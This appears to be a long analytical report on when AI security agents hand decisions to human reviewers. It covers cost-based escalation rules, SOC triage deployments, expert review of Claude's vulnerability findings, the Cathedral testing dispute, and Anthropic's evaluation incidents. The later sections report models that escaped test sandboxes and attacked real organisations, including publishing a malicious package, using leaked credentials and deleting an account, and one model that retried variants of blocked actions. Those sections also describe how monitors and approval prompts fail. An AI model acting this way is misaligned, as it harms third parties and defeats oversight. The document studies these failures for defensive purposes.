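Defensive work needs different figures, because blocking a legitimate action might cost as much as allowing a harmful one if the refusal leaves an intruder in the network. Setting B to $10,000 as well raises the upper limit from 15% to about 91%, so nearly every doubtful action should go to an analyst and automatic refusal is rarely sensible.

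The formulas don't account for reviewers who refuse legitimate work. If reviewers did this 5% of the time, the range in the main example would move only slightly, to between 0.3% and 14%. The formulas also assign a finite loss to every violation, but a testing firm may consider breaking into a stranger's server unacceptable whatever the benefit. It needs a fixed prohibition for such cases.

The threshold for escalating also depends on whether the person checks one action or takes over the job. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that can hand its task to a senior, who succeeds with probability q whatever the agent would have done. Near the end of the task, the agent should escalate if its own chance of success is below q − (cost of escalating / L). With q at 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, it should escalate only if its chance of failure is above about 10%, compared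 with 0.2% for a check on a proposed action. The threshold is higher because a senior who starts afresh can fail where the agent would have succeeded, whereas a good reviewer mostly removes errors. This is a reason to ask people about a specific action, with the evidence attached, before asking them to take over.

### Decisions that belong with people

Some decisions should go to a person however confident the judge is, because the person has authority or information that the model lacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a rule that passes a decision to a human if confidence is low, the cost is above the agent's spending limit, or the action can't be undone.

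OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, goes further for security testing in its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*. The standard calls for a human decision before irreversible actions, and for escalation when the scope is uncertain, a finding is unexpected, the impact passes a limit, or a legal question arises. It is an early version, 0.1.0. According to the project's overview, *APTS*, the standard has 173 requirements, 19 of them on human oversight, and no certification body, so a vendor may assess itself.

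Unclear authorisation is the most obvious reason to call in a human. If the instructions can be read two ways, the judge can't work out what the client permitted by reasoning further. The five *ScopeJudge* experts were split on about 12% of calls, so even an experienced reviewer may have to ask the client. The client's answer should then go into the written scope, or the same question will come up again on the next run.

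The same should apply when it is unclear who owns a system. An address on the client's list may have passed to another company, or a permitted website may lead to a supplier's server. The client can't authorise an attack on either. A person can ask the client or the hosting company, and the agent should leave the machine alone until there is an answer.

Irreversible changes include deleting data and overwriting a live system. The cost rule assumes reasonably good estimates of p and L, and nobody can correct a bad estimate after one of these actions. The list of actions that need approval has to be short, though. Emails and requests to live websites are also irreversible, strictly speaking, but a reviewer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. For the most destructive commands, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a block that nobody can bypass. It reserves mandatory human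 approval for ambiguous or high-risk steps.

On the defensive side, *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide from the search and security software company Elastic, suggests pausing for an analyst before isolating a machine, blocking a user or deleting data. The first two can be reversed but can interrupt someone's work in the meantime, so whether they warrant a pause depends on the machine or user.

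A password that an agent finds may open systems the client never mentioned, or belong to an employee's private account, so using it may be out of scope even if finding it was allowed. If the agent finds personal data, a lawyer may need to say who may see it and whom the client has to inform. *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, from the penetration-testing vendor Sprocket Security, requires such data to stay within authorised boundaries. It also treats extracting whole tables as a failure when one row would prove the flaw. An agent can follow that limit on its own and leave the decision about any further access to a person.

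Possible harm to third parties belongs on the list because the client can't consent on their behalf. Sprocket Security gives the example of sending hundreds of test inputs through a form that reaches real users. Even if the form is in scope, those users never agreed to take part. A person can arrange a quieter test, warn the recipients, or decide that the result isn't worth the disturbance.

Finally, an agent that believes it is in an exercise may see signs that the target is real, such as customer records or a working company's website. The agent can't easily tell, since a good practice network imitates a real one, but the person who set up the exercise can usually find out in minutes. If the target is real, the permission given in the instructions no longer applies, so the agent should stop the whole run, not just the next call.

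These rules and the cost calculation both draw on the same reviewers' time. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that enterprises will soon deploy agents by the thousands. If 1,000 agents each made 49 calls a day and 1% of those needed review, people would have to answer 490 requests daily. The list above works only if most runs never trigger it. A team whose runs trigger it more often should narrow its agents' tasks or clarify its scopes before hiring more reviewers.

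### What the reviewer should see

Fleming and colleagues want the request to state the agent's goal, the proposed plan, the judge's uncertainty, and the reason for escalation, for example that the plan changes the firewall. In its advice on approvals in incident response, Elastic adds the exact target and settings, the expected effect, and the supporting evidence. It warns that without evidence, an approval button "only asks a person to accept the automation's confidence". That is a fair objection to showing an uncertainty score alone, especially an uncalibrated one.

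In the helpdesk case, a useful request would include the particular ticket the agent wants to reassign to its own account, the exact wording of the instruction that forbids changes of ownership, the consequence that the ticket would leave its present owner, and an alternative, such as reporting the hidden ticket without touching it. A reviewer could then decide in under a minute. If the request showed only the raw command, the reviewer would have to work out all of this.

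Each approval should cover one action. The Cisco example breaks this rule because the analyst gives a single approval for isolating the database, copying its traffic and restoring a backup. An analyst might well want to isolate the database immediately but preserve evidence before anyone restores it.

The way a question is presented can also influence the operator's answer. In *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions*, the software engineer jorgeraad (2026) points out that a model may write the summary, choose the options and preselect one of them. The log would then record that an operator approved the action, but not that the safer choice was hard to see. The proposal, which OWASP accepted as optional advice, is to record every option the model considered, including those it removed, and whether the operator made an active choice or just clicked through the default.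 For serious actions, it recommends preselecting no answer and making refusal as prominent as approval. For the most severe actions, it also suggests having operators type a confirmation. These measures draw on general research into how people choose, and the proposal includes no test of them with penetration testers.

A yes-or-no question doesn't suit every case. An internet draft by Sato has separate types of interaction for clarifying something before an action, confirming an action, and choosing among options. If an agent doesn't know who owns a server it is about to scan, it should ask who the owner is, because a reviewer asked only to approve the scan might guess.

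A request for human review can leak information. If the request concerns a password or a medical record, the agent should describe the item and its location without copying the item into an email or chat message. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises putting the supporting material in the same authenticated interface where the reviewer decides, or behind a link that expires soon.

### What the agent does while it waits

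OWASP's standard requires a pause that preserves the state of the run, a time limit on the human's decision, and a safe default if the limit passes without one. With its state preserved, the agent can resume where it stopped instead of repeating scans that strain the client's network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests notifying the person by email or chat and resuming after approval, which suits long jobs where nobody is watching the screen.

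While it waits for a human's answer, the agent can write up findings it already has or continue permitted work that doesn't depend on the answer. It shouldn't look for another way to do what it has just asked about. ClawSentry guards against this by recording blocked and deferred actions and comparing later actions with them, even if the agent has switched tools or reworded the command. When Wang and colleagues turned this safeguard off, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 19.3%. If the doubt is about the whole job, as when a practice target may be real, the agent should do nothing more on the network.

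AWS suggests that if nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or to management, or the system should fall back to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. In a penetration test, blocking is nearly always right because the client loses only some time. During an intrusion, blocking may be wrong because the attacker can keep copying data while the request waits. A security team could decide in advance that if no analyst responds, its agent may cut off certain machines for 30 minutes but may never delete or restore anything.

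Approvals should expire too. An analyst may agree at noon to isolate a server based on evidence that is wrong by three o'clock. Elastic recommends that late requests fail instead of running without their original context, and the ten-minute pass in the Cisco example serves a similar purpose. Before carrying out an approved action, the software should also check that the target and command haven't changed since the reviewer saw them.

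## Alert triage and vulnerability reports: when the model and the human expert disagree

The Cisco design and ClawSentry both leave difficult cases to a person, but neither came with evidence of how well that person would judge them. People already work alongside AI agents in security operations centres and vulnerability programmes, so these settings offer some evidence of how often the two disagree and who is right.

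When the model and the human expert disagree about an alert or a vulnerability report, somebody can often check later which of them was mistaken, by finding out whether the alert came from an intruder or whether the reported flaw exists. Arguments over scope, such as whether a tester may reassign a ticket, are different because they depend on what the client meant.

### Fixed rules in a mobile network

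In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, an engineer describes five agents that help protect a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network that sets up connections and routes customers' traffic. An ordinary anomaly detector examines the network's measurements first, and only unusual samples reach a language model. A triage agent then classifies the event. If the pattern is new, a second agent writes a detection rule for it, a third proposes a way to contain the threat, and a fourth supplies facts about the equipment and the customers who depend on it. The fifth agent, the reviewer, must approve any change to the network.

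The reviewer submits each proposal to a policy written as ordinary code rather than making its own judgment about safety. The policy can allow the action, reject it, or send it to an analyst with the agents' reasoning attached. The engineer's sample policy sets these limits for actions that run without an analyst's approval.

| Action | Most customer traffic it may put at risk | Least confidence required |
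|---|---|---|
| Deploy a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| Contain a threat | 0.2% | 0.9 |

The case also goes to an analyst if the action can't be undone or the agent's confidence is too low. Even small changes to a few sensitive pieces of equipment always go to an analyst.

In the article's text, an action that would put too much traffic at risk goes to an analyst, but the sample code rejects it. The text's rule is better. If an intruder has reached equipment that carries 1% of the traffic, an automatic rejection could leave the intruder there without anyone considering whether the disruption was worth it.

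A more serious weakness is that the agent proposing an action estimates both numbers itself. If it misjudges a server as nearly idle, it can report a small effect and high confidence, and the code will approve its plan. Fixed code makes the decision predictable, but it can't correct a bad estimate. The operator could reduce this risk by calculating the affected traffic from live network data.

A separate program checks approved changes to the computing platform and blocks unsafe ones, such as a change that would allow traffic from anywhere. Agents fixing a connection problem sometimes widen access until the symptom goes away, and the program blocks the resulting change no matter how convincing the agent's reasons were.

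The engineer reports that the operator now takes about 40% less time both to detect incidents and to respond to them. The agents have produced more than 80 detection rules, and the human work per rule has fallen from three hours to about 15 minutes. These figures come from the operator's own benchmark and incident records, and they don't show how many containment actions were mistaken or how often analysts overruled the agents. The system may also be newer than the article's references to production suggest. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), a post on an open-source foundation's site about work at the telecom company Orange, appears to describe the same platform. In June, that platform was still in active development, with a rollout underway.

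### What runs without an analyst

The software company Figma built an agent that investigates alerts by reading company logs and querying more than 100 other sources. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security*, the agent can also write code fixes, but it submits them as drafts by default, so an engineer decides whether to use them. Figma reports that its engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster with the agent.

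Figma's system also lowers the severity of some alerts, which has cut pages to on-call engineers by 20%. This may be riskier than drafting code, even though it changes nothing on the systems under attack. If the agent downgrades an alert about a real intrusion, the engineer isn't paged and the intrusion continues. The 20% reduction is an improvement only if the downgraded alerts were harmless. Figma could check this by having engineers investigate a random sample of them without seeing the agent's conclusions.

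At Elastic, fixed queries close obvious false alarms before any model runs. Agents then investigate the remaining alerts and assemble a case for an analyst, which Elastic says takes under 3 minutes instead of 30. *Scaling security in the age of AI, part 2*, from the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, describes an agent that may approve code changes only if they follow well-understood, low-risk patterns. The agent passes all other changes to a person, with the context it has gathered.

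SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that the security company's agent contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own. There is a reasonable case for this, because a thief can do a lot of damage with a stolen account before an analyst responds, and a locked-out employee can usually get access back later. That case still depends on the agent's confidence being justified.

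daily.dev's *Streamlining security investigations with agents*, a summary of Slack's own account, describes how Director, Expert and Critic agents investigate alerts together while analysts supervise. The agents carried out more than 7,500 investigations in the first quarter and noticed things an analyst might have missed, such as exposed credentials. These examples are promising, but neither they nor the number of investigations shows how many of the agents' conclusions were correct.

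*Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, by Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino, explains that security teams leave most low-severity alerts uninvestigated because there are so many. Databricks now uses 17 agents to examine all of its own low-severity alerts. The company reports more than 6,500 analyst hours saved and a true-positive rate ten times that of its high- and medium-severity escalations. Even a mediocre agent can help with alerts that nobody would have read, because its misses leave the team no worse off, but it could do harm if it closed alerts that analysts used to investigate.

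### What 95% agreement can hide

Salesforce, the business-software company, found in its own test on past security cases that its triage agent agreed with analysts about 95% of the time. People still handle cases in which the agent has low confidence.

Overall agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when real attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 alerts, 50 of them from real attacks, and compares two agents' verdicts with the correct answers.

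| | Agent that closes every alert | Agent that catches most attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks caught, of 50 | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms raised, of 950 | 0 | 45 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 95% | 95% |

An agent that triggers no approval requests may still be useless. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* points out that an agent that dismissed every alert would score as well on this measure as a useful one, because closing alerts is within its permitted tier.

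One advantage of past cases is that analysts decided them before the agent existed, so they can't have copied its answers. When analysts see the agent's verdict before deciding, agreement may rise because the agent has improved or because the analysts have stopped checking.

The analysts' old decisions may also have been wrong. Someone should reinvestigate the 5% of cases where the agent and the analyst disagreed, preferably without knowing which answer came from which. A sample of the cases where they agreed is also worth reinvestigating, since both may have missed the same attack.

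Agreement on the verdict is also weak evidence that the agent reasoned well. If someone logs in from two distant places within four minutes, an agent may correctly raise the alarm without considering whether the employee was using a VPN, which can make a login appear to come from another country. Elastic suggests also measuring whether an agent considered several explanations, found the relevant evidence and supported its claims with it. An agent that reached the right answer by inventing a connection will probably get a later case wrong.

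### Outside experts and Claude's bug reports

The largest published comparison of model and human security verdicts is about vulnerabilities. Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. It has six outside security firms reproduce findings, decide whether they are real and rate their severity. Confirmed flaws then go to the software's maintainers.

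By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. With so many cases, chance is unlikely to explain this high rate. But Anthropic supplied the cases and gave priority to the more serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 that no firm had reviewed. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

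The definition of a confirmed finding includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the affected code. That is a fair way to measure how often Claude invents a flaw, but it is less useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many reports will need work.

The experts disagreed with Claude much more often about how severe a vulnerability was than about whether it was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, rejected 165 as not real and accepted another 493 as real but rated them below high. The other 1,094 kept a high or critical rating.

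Anthropic had reported a better result from an earlier and much smaller comparison, in which contractors agreed with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites that figure and objects that the public didn't know how often the model had flagged sound code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticises the company for extrapolating from those 198 reviews to thousands of severe flaws. The larger sample partly supports the critics, because the ratings held up less well than the first figure suggested. It also shows that Claude had found more than a thousand serious flaws by late May.

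Maintainers were harsher than the firms. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger. The table includes his comparison alongside the others.

| What the experts judged | Cases | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding was real, to November 2026 | 6,376 | Outside firms | 94.2% real |
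| Whether a finding Claude rated high or critical was real, May 2026 | 1,752 | Mostly outside firms | 90.6% real |
| Whether those same findings were high or critical | 1,752 | Mostly outside firms | 62.4% confirmed |
| Whether Claude's severity rating was right, early reports | 198 | Contractors | 89% agreement |
| Severity of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer | Not given | Maintainers | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

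Maintainers know how people use their software, which may explain much of the gap. A flaw in code that no outsider can reach is real but not urgent. Experts at the security company Tenable saw a similar pattern when they spent more than 500 hours testing Mythos Preview. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that only a fraction of the findings were true exposures after the experts checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit them and whether existing defences already covered them. Maintainers may also be biased towards lower ratings, since a critical rating means urgent work for them and bad publicity for the project.

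Some of Garrity's other evidence is weaker. He doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn because it duplicated a known issue or because somebody edited its details and it received a new entry. A real flaw can also wait months for a repair. His example from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more direct. The maintainer accepted one of five findings as a vulnerability, called one an ordinary bug and dismissed three. Five findings from one project are too few to set against 6,376, but they show that a maintainer can dismiss most of the findings he receives even when the overall true-positive rate is high.

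The confirmation rate has risen since May, when Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that 1,726 of 1,900 reviewed findings had been confirmed. Subtracting those figures from November's suggests that the firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed in between. Claude may have become more accurate, or Anthropic may have sent the firms easier cases. Reviewers who had seen Claude proved right nine times in ten may also have become more willing to agree with it. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

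### Ways to settle a disagreement

Reproducing the problem is the best way to settle whether a flaw exists. The outside firms reproduce each finding, and Anthropic's bug bounty rules require people who report flaws in its own systems to supply a working demonstration. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI without further action. Once both parties see the demonstration work, it no longer matters who was more confident. A failed attempt proves less, because the reviewer may have used a different version of the software or configured it differently.

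An analyst usually can't replay an intrusion but can look for evidence outside the model's report. If the disagreement is over a login from Lisbon, the analyst can phone the employee. If it is over a suspicious file, the computer's records may show whether anyone opened it.

Severity is harder to judge because a demonstration doesn't show how many people the flaw endangers. The maintainer is usually best placed to judge the risk to the whole project, while a company that uses the software has to judge the risk to its own systems. Anthropic's ledger keeps the ratings from Claude, the firm and the maintainer separate. If a firm later revises its rating, the published record still includes the original. Other teams should keep the same kind of record for any disputed verdict, because a single final rating would hide who was wrong and how often.

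During an attack there may be no time for a second opinion, so the analyst on duty needs to be able to override the agent at once and give a reason. A second analyst can examine the case the next day, and will be a better check if they investigate before reading the agent's verdict or the first analyst's.

Penetration testing suits a stricter rule, under which either the judge model or a human reviewer can stop an action but only the reviewer can authorise it. Suppose the judge misses 10% of violations and the reviewer misses 30%. If their mistakes were independent, 3% of violations would get past both. But if the judge refuses 7% of legitimate actions and the reviewer refuses 5%, together they would stop about 12% of legitimate work. A testing firm might well accept the resulting delay to avoid breaking into a third party's server.

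The same rule could be dangerous in a SOC, where stopping the agent may leave the intruder free to continue. The 5G operator instead lets its agents carry out small, reversible containment actions unaided and reserves sensitive equipment for analysts. Any of these arrangements can work if the team decides in advance which one applies, so that analysts know before an attack whether the reviewer agent can block them.

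### Following a wrong model and rejecting a right one

The strongest evidence of people following a wrong AI comes from coding, where Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions. Elastic argues that SOC analysts are unlikely to do better, since they face more requests with more at stake. When an agent has been right 99 times out of 100, the analyst starts confirming its answers instead of investigating. Elastic sells monitoring software, and analysts have training that the testers may have lacked, but a security team shouldn't assume that training is enough.

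Reviewers can also agree with a mistaken agent because the evidence they see is false. Research by the security company Wiz, mentioned in InfoQ's article on Figma, found that malicious code projects could trick six AI coding assistants while the user saw a harmless-looking approval request. Even a careful reviewer would have approved these requests unless they had checked the action outside the request itself.

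To tell whether reviewers are paying attention, Elastic suggests measuring how long each approval takes, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they open the evidence or read only the summary. A team can also check whether quick approvals lead to worse outcomes than slow ones. If every approval takes three seconds, even in complicated cases, the reviewers aren't examining the evidence. A low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive. Random audits of the reviewers' decisions can help show which is true.

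Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct verdict from the model. Anthropic notes in its Glasswing update that maintainers face a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, so a tired maintainer may dismiss a real flaw because the report reads like earlier false ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the outside firms can be wrong too. A second firm could check for this error by trying to reproduce a sample of the 367 findings they rejected, without knowing the first firm's verdict.

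When the model is already accurate, a small amount of unjustified rejection can outweigh the benefit of review. Let *e* be the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right verdicts that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If a model judges 1,000 alerts and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who corrects 20% of the wrong verdicts fixes 10. If the same reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 right verdicts, they create 19 new mistakes. The total rises from 50 to 59, so the team would have done better without the review. With these figures, review helps only if the reviewer overturns no more than about 1% of the right verdicts.

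This counts all mistakes equally, although a missed intrusion usually does far more harm than a needless investigation. A reviewer who wrongly reopened 19 harmless alerts but caught 10 real attacks would be well worth having. A team therefore needs to measure both kinds of error separately for attacks and harmless alerts. It can measure both with planted test cases, if they include some in which the model is right but looks wrong.

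Changing the model can upset whatever balance the reviewers have reached, so a team would be wise to treat a new model as untested and return to close review until it has measured the model's errors on the team's own alerts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that two models from the same company escalated at very different levels of accuracy. Elastic recommends writing down the method for investigating alerts separately from the model, and argues that trust earned under one model can then carry over to the next after a targeted check. Even if that trust doesn't carry over, written methods are useful because a team can test them and show them to a regulator.

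### Teaching the system from overturned verdicts

A team that keeps correcting the same mistake will want to turn the correction into a rule. Figma's triage agent remembers past alerts, guidance on how to behave, and what it has learned about the structure of the company's databases. Figma's engineers say this memory did more than anything else to make the system useful over time. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Figma's separate agents for finding vulnerabilities share a written policy of 68 precedents, so one ruling can guide both the agent that reviews new code and the agent that audits old code.

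An agent that learns from a reviewer's corrections can also learn the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose an analyst sees a server sending out a large file at 2 a.m., assumes it is a backup and overrules the agent's alarm. The agent stores a note that night-time transfers from this server are harmless, and from then on it closes every such alert. If the first transfer was a theft, the thief can keep taking files the same way. Analysts will not see another alert of that kind, so they will not correct the note, and the measured agreement between them and the agent will improve.

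A narrower rule would have limited the damage. It could have applied only to the backup service's address and the account that runs the job, and expired after three months. Before the team accepted the rule, a second person could have confirmed with the server's owner that a backup was due, and the team could have tested the rule on old cases to see whether it would have closed any real attack. Continuing to send analysts a random sample of closed alerts would catch some of the bad rules that these checks missed.

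The 5G operator keeps its rules and thresholds in separate, versioned files, so its security team can tighten a threshold without touching the rules and can undo a change that turns out badly. A note in an agent's memory needs a version history too, along with a link to the case that prompted it, so that someone who later discovers the verdict was wrong can find and remove what the agent learned from it.

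Figma's code reviewer shows why such feedback is hard to do without. Figma's engineers advise improving precision before recall, but a collection of old bugs can measure only recall, because every item in it is a real flaw. To measure precision, somebody has to judge which of the reviewer's new reports are false. Figma says its reviewer reached 80% precision within a month, so about one report in five was still wrong. If engineers dismiss a real flaw as a false alarm, the measured precision falls and the system may learn to stop reporting that kind of flaw.

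An action's outcome is better evidence than anyone's opinion of it beforehand. With hindsight, the engineer behind the 5G system would have added an auditor that checks whether each action had its expected effect and uses the results to adjust the policy. If the agents predicted that isolating a machine would affect 0.1% of traffic and it affected 2%, the auditor could record the error whether or not an analyst had approved the plan. An auditor can detect that customers lost their connection, but many other outcomes stay hidden, such as a real intrusion whose alert the agent closed.

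### The Cathedral dispute

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents entered through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, internal messages and meeting transcripts. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of these systems, but said they had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

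Anthropic and Cathedral both accept that the agents got in, but they disagree about how serious the findings were and how Cathedral conducted the test. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Chowdhary reports that Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find.

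Cathedral's agents may have exceeded that permission. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, even if they appear under an Anthropic web address. If the agents entered software that a vendor was running, the policy didn't cover that system, and Anthropic could not have given permission on the vendor's behalf. If Anthropic was running the vendor's software on its own machines, the policy probably did cover it. Neither company has publicly named the vendors or the flaws, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

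Under the bug bounty rules of May 2026, researchers must also exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, must not deliberately read communications, and must not keep what they find. Even if Cathedral accessed as little as possible, as it says in its defence, it seems to have gone further than these rules allow if they applied to the test and the access was deliberate. The logs could show whether an agent opened one message by accident or searched through many.

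However, Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look minor, while Cathedral, a new company, has an interest in making it look serious. Anthropic's rules also give it "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith. A system's owner may decide what testers can do there, but that gives it no special authority over how severe the flaws were. An independent expert with access to both companies' logs could assess the severity of the flaws separately from whether the testing was permitted.

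Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. A defender's monitor has trouble telling a permitted test from an attack because both use the same methods. Anthropic's bounty rules deal with this by requiring researchers to put their username in each web request, so that its staff can trace the traffic to a person.

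On the tester's side, a judge model with both of Anthropic's documents could have paused the run when a login page showed a vendor's name, or when the first salary record appeared. The case then needed to go to Anthropic, and to the vendor if it was running the system, before the agents continued. Passing it to a Cathedral employee would not have been enough, because that employee would have had the same documents and might have read them the same way.

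## Anthropic's evaluation incidents: which monitors would have caught them

Months before Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems, Anthropic's own models broke into other organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. No monitor stopped them, and Anthropic found the break-ins only later, when it searched its records. It then ran several of its monitors on three of the incidents to see which would have raised an alarm. The results compare different kinds of monitor on break-ins at real organisations, but the sample is tiny.

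### Four incidents in capture-the-flag tests

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret string. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

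In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its login credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the vendor's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its practice target, a fictional company, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. It did this in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

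The environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for a replacement, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also got into a third party's machine, where it collected passwords and read one person's private information.

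Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the activity. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but Mythos 5 carried on and was preparing another when its session timed out.

In the Opus 4.6 run, the agent tried eight times to end its task. Simple software could have detected this without a judge model, and a person should look at such a case whether or not the agent has broken any rules. When Anthropic later gave the internal research model a working way to abandon an impossible task, the model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An alert for a dead target or a failed attempt to stop might therefore have stopped two of the four incidents before the agent reached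 anyone else's system.

### Searching the records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and started searching its own records. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the search.

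This first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It was an agentic search, meaning that a model chose what to look for and where. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found among them the Opus 4.6 break-in, which had happened in January. The mistake seems to have been in choosing which records to examine, so a more accurate judge model would not have corrected it.

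The six runs that Anthropic identified in July were about one in every 23,500 it searched. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,400 false alarms. Rare violations create the same difficulty for the *ScopeJudge* judges, but here the base rate comes from real records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many non-security evaluations. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

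Dividing the work this way made the search practical, because looking for an address takes far less computation than asking a model to judge a transcript. But the first stage could miss a run whose record contained no recognisable sign of an outside connection. Finding the four known incidents is also a fairly weak test of the search. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

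### What each monitor would have done

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through its monitors, but not the Opus 4.6 run. For Opus 4.7, the offline monitor's figure covers only the period of the attack.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
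| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged once the agent wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not given | No flags |

The cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude to attack others, would have ended all three runs almost immediately. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, and the classifiers reacted to the exercise's instructions within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the agent had reached the internet.

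These classifiers would have prevented both the break-ins and the exercises. Anthropic leaves them out of its cybersecurity tests because they detect hacking, which an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise is supposed to do. Their success in the replay is therefore no evidence that they can distinguish an attack on a practice machine from an attack on a stranger's server.

Auto mode, the Claude Code feature that checks actions before they run, would have denied most of what Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did. In a limited number of follow-up tests, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of a blocked action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to looking around. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the harm in both cases. That is plausible, but a third of Mythos 5's actions would have gone through, and the published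 figures don't show how many of those were harmful.

Auto mode denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the company had told the classifier not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. A penetration testing firm that writes exceptions for attack techniques could easily have the same problem, because each exception makes the monitor less likely to catch an agent using that technique on the wrong machine.

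Even a 7% denial rate could have brought in a person, because auto mode normally asks the user after 20 denials in one session. If that rate applied to the whole run of about 1,330 actions, it would have produced about 93 denials. But the first 20 might have come after the break-in, and an unattended run would have had no user to ask. The user might also have approved the action, as most testers in Anthropic's earlier study did when they saw a dangerous command.

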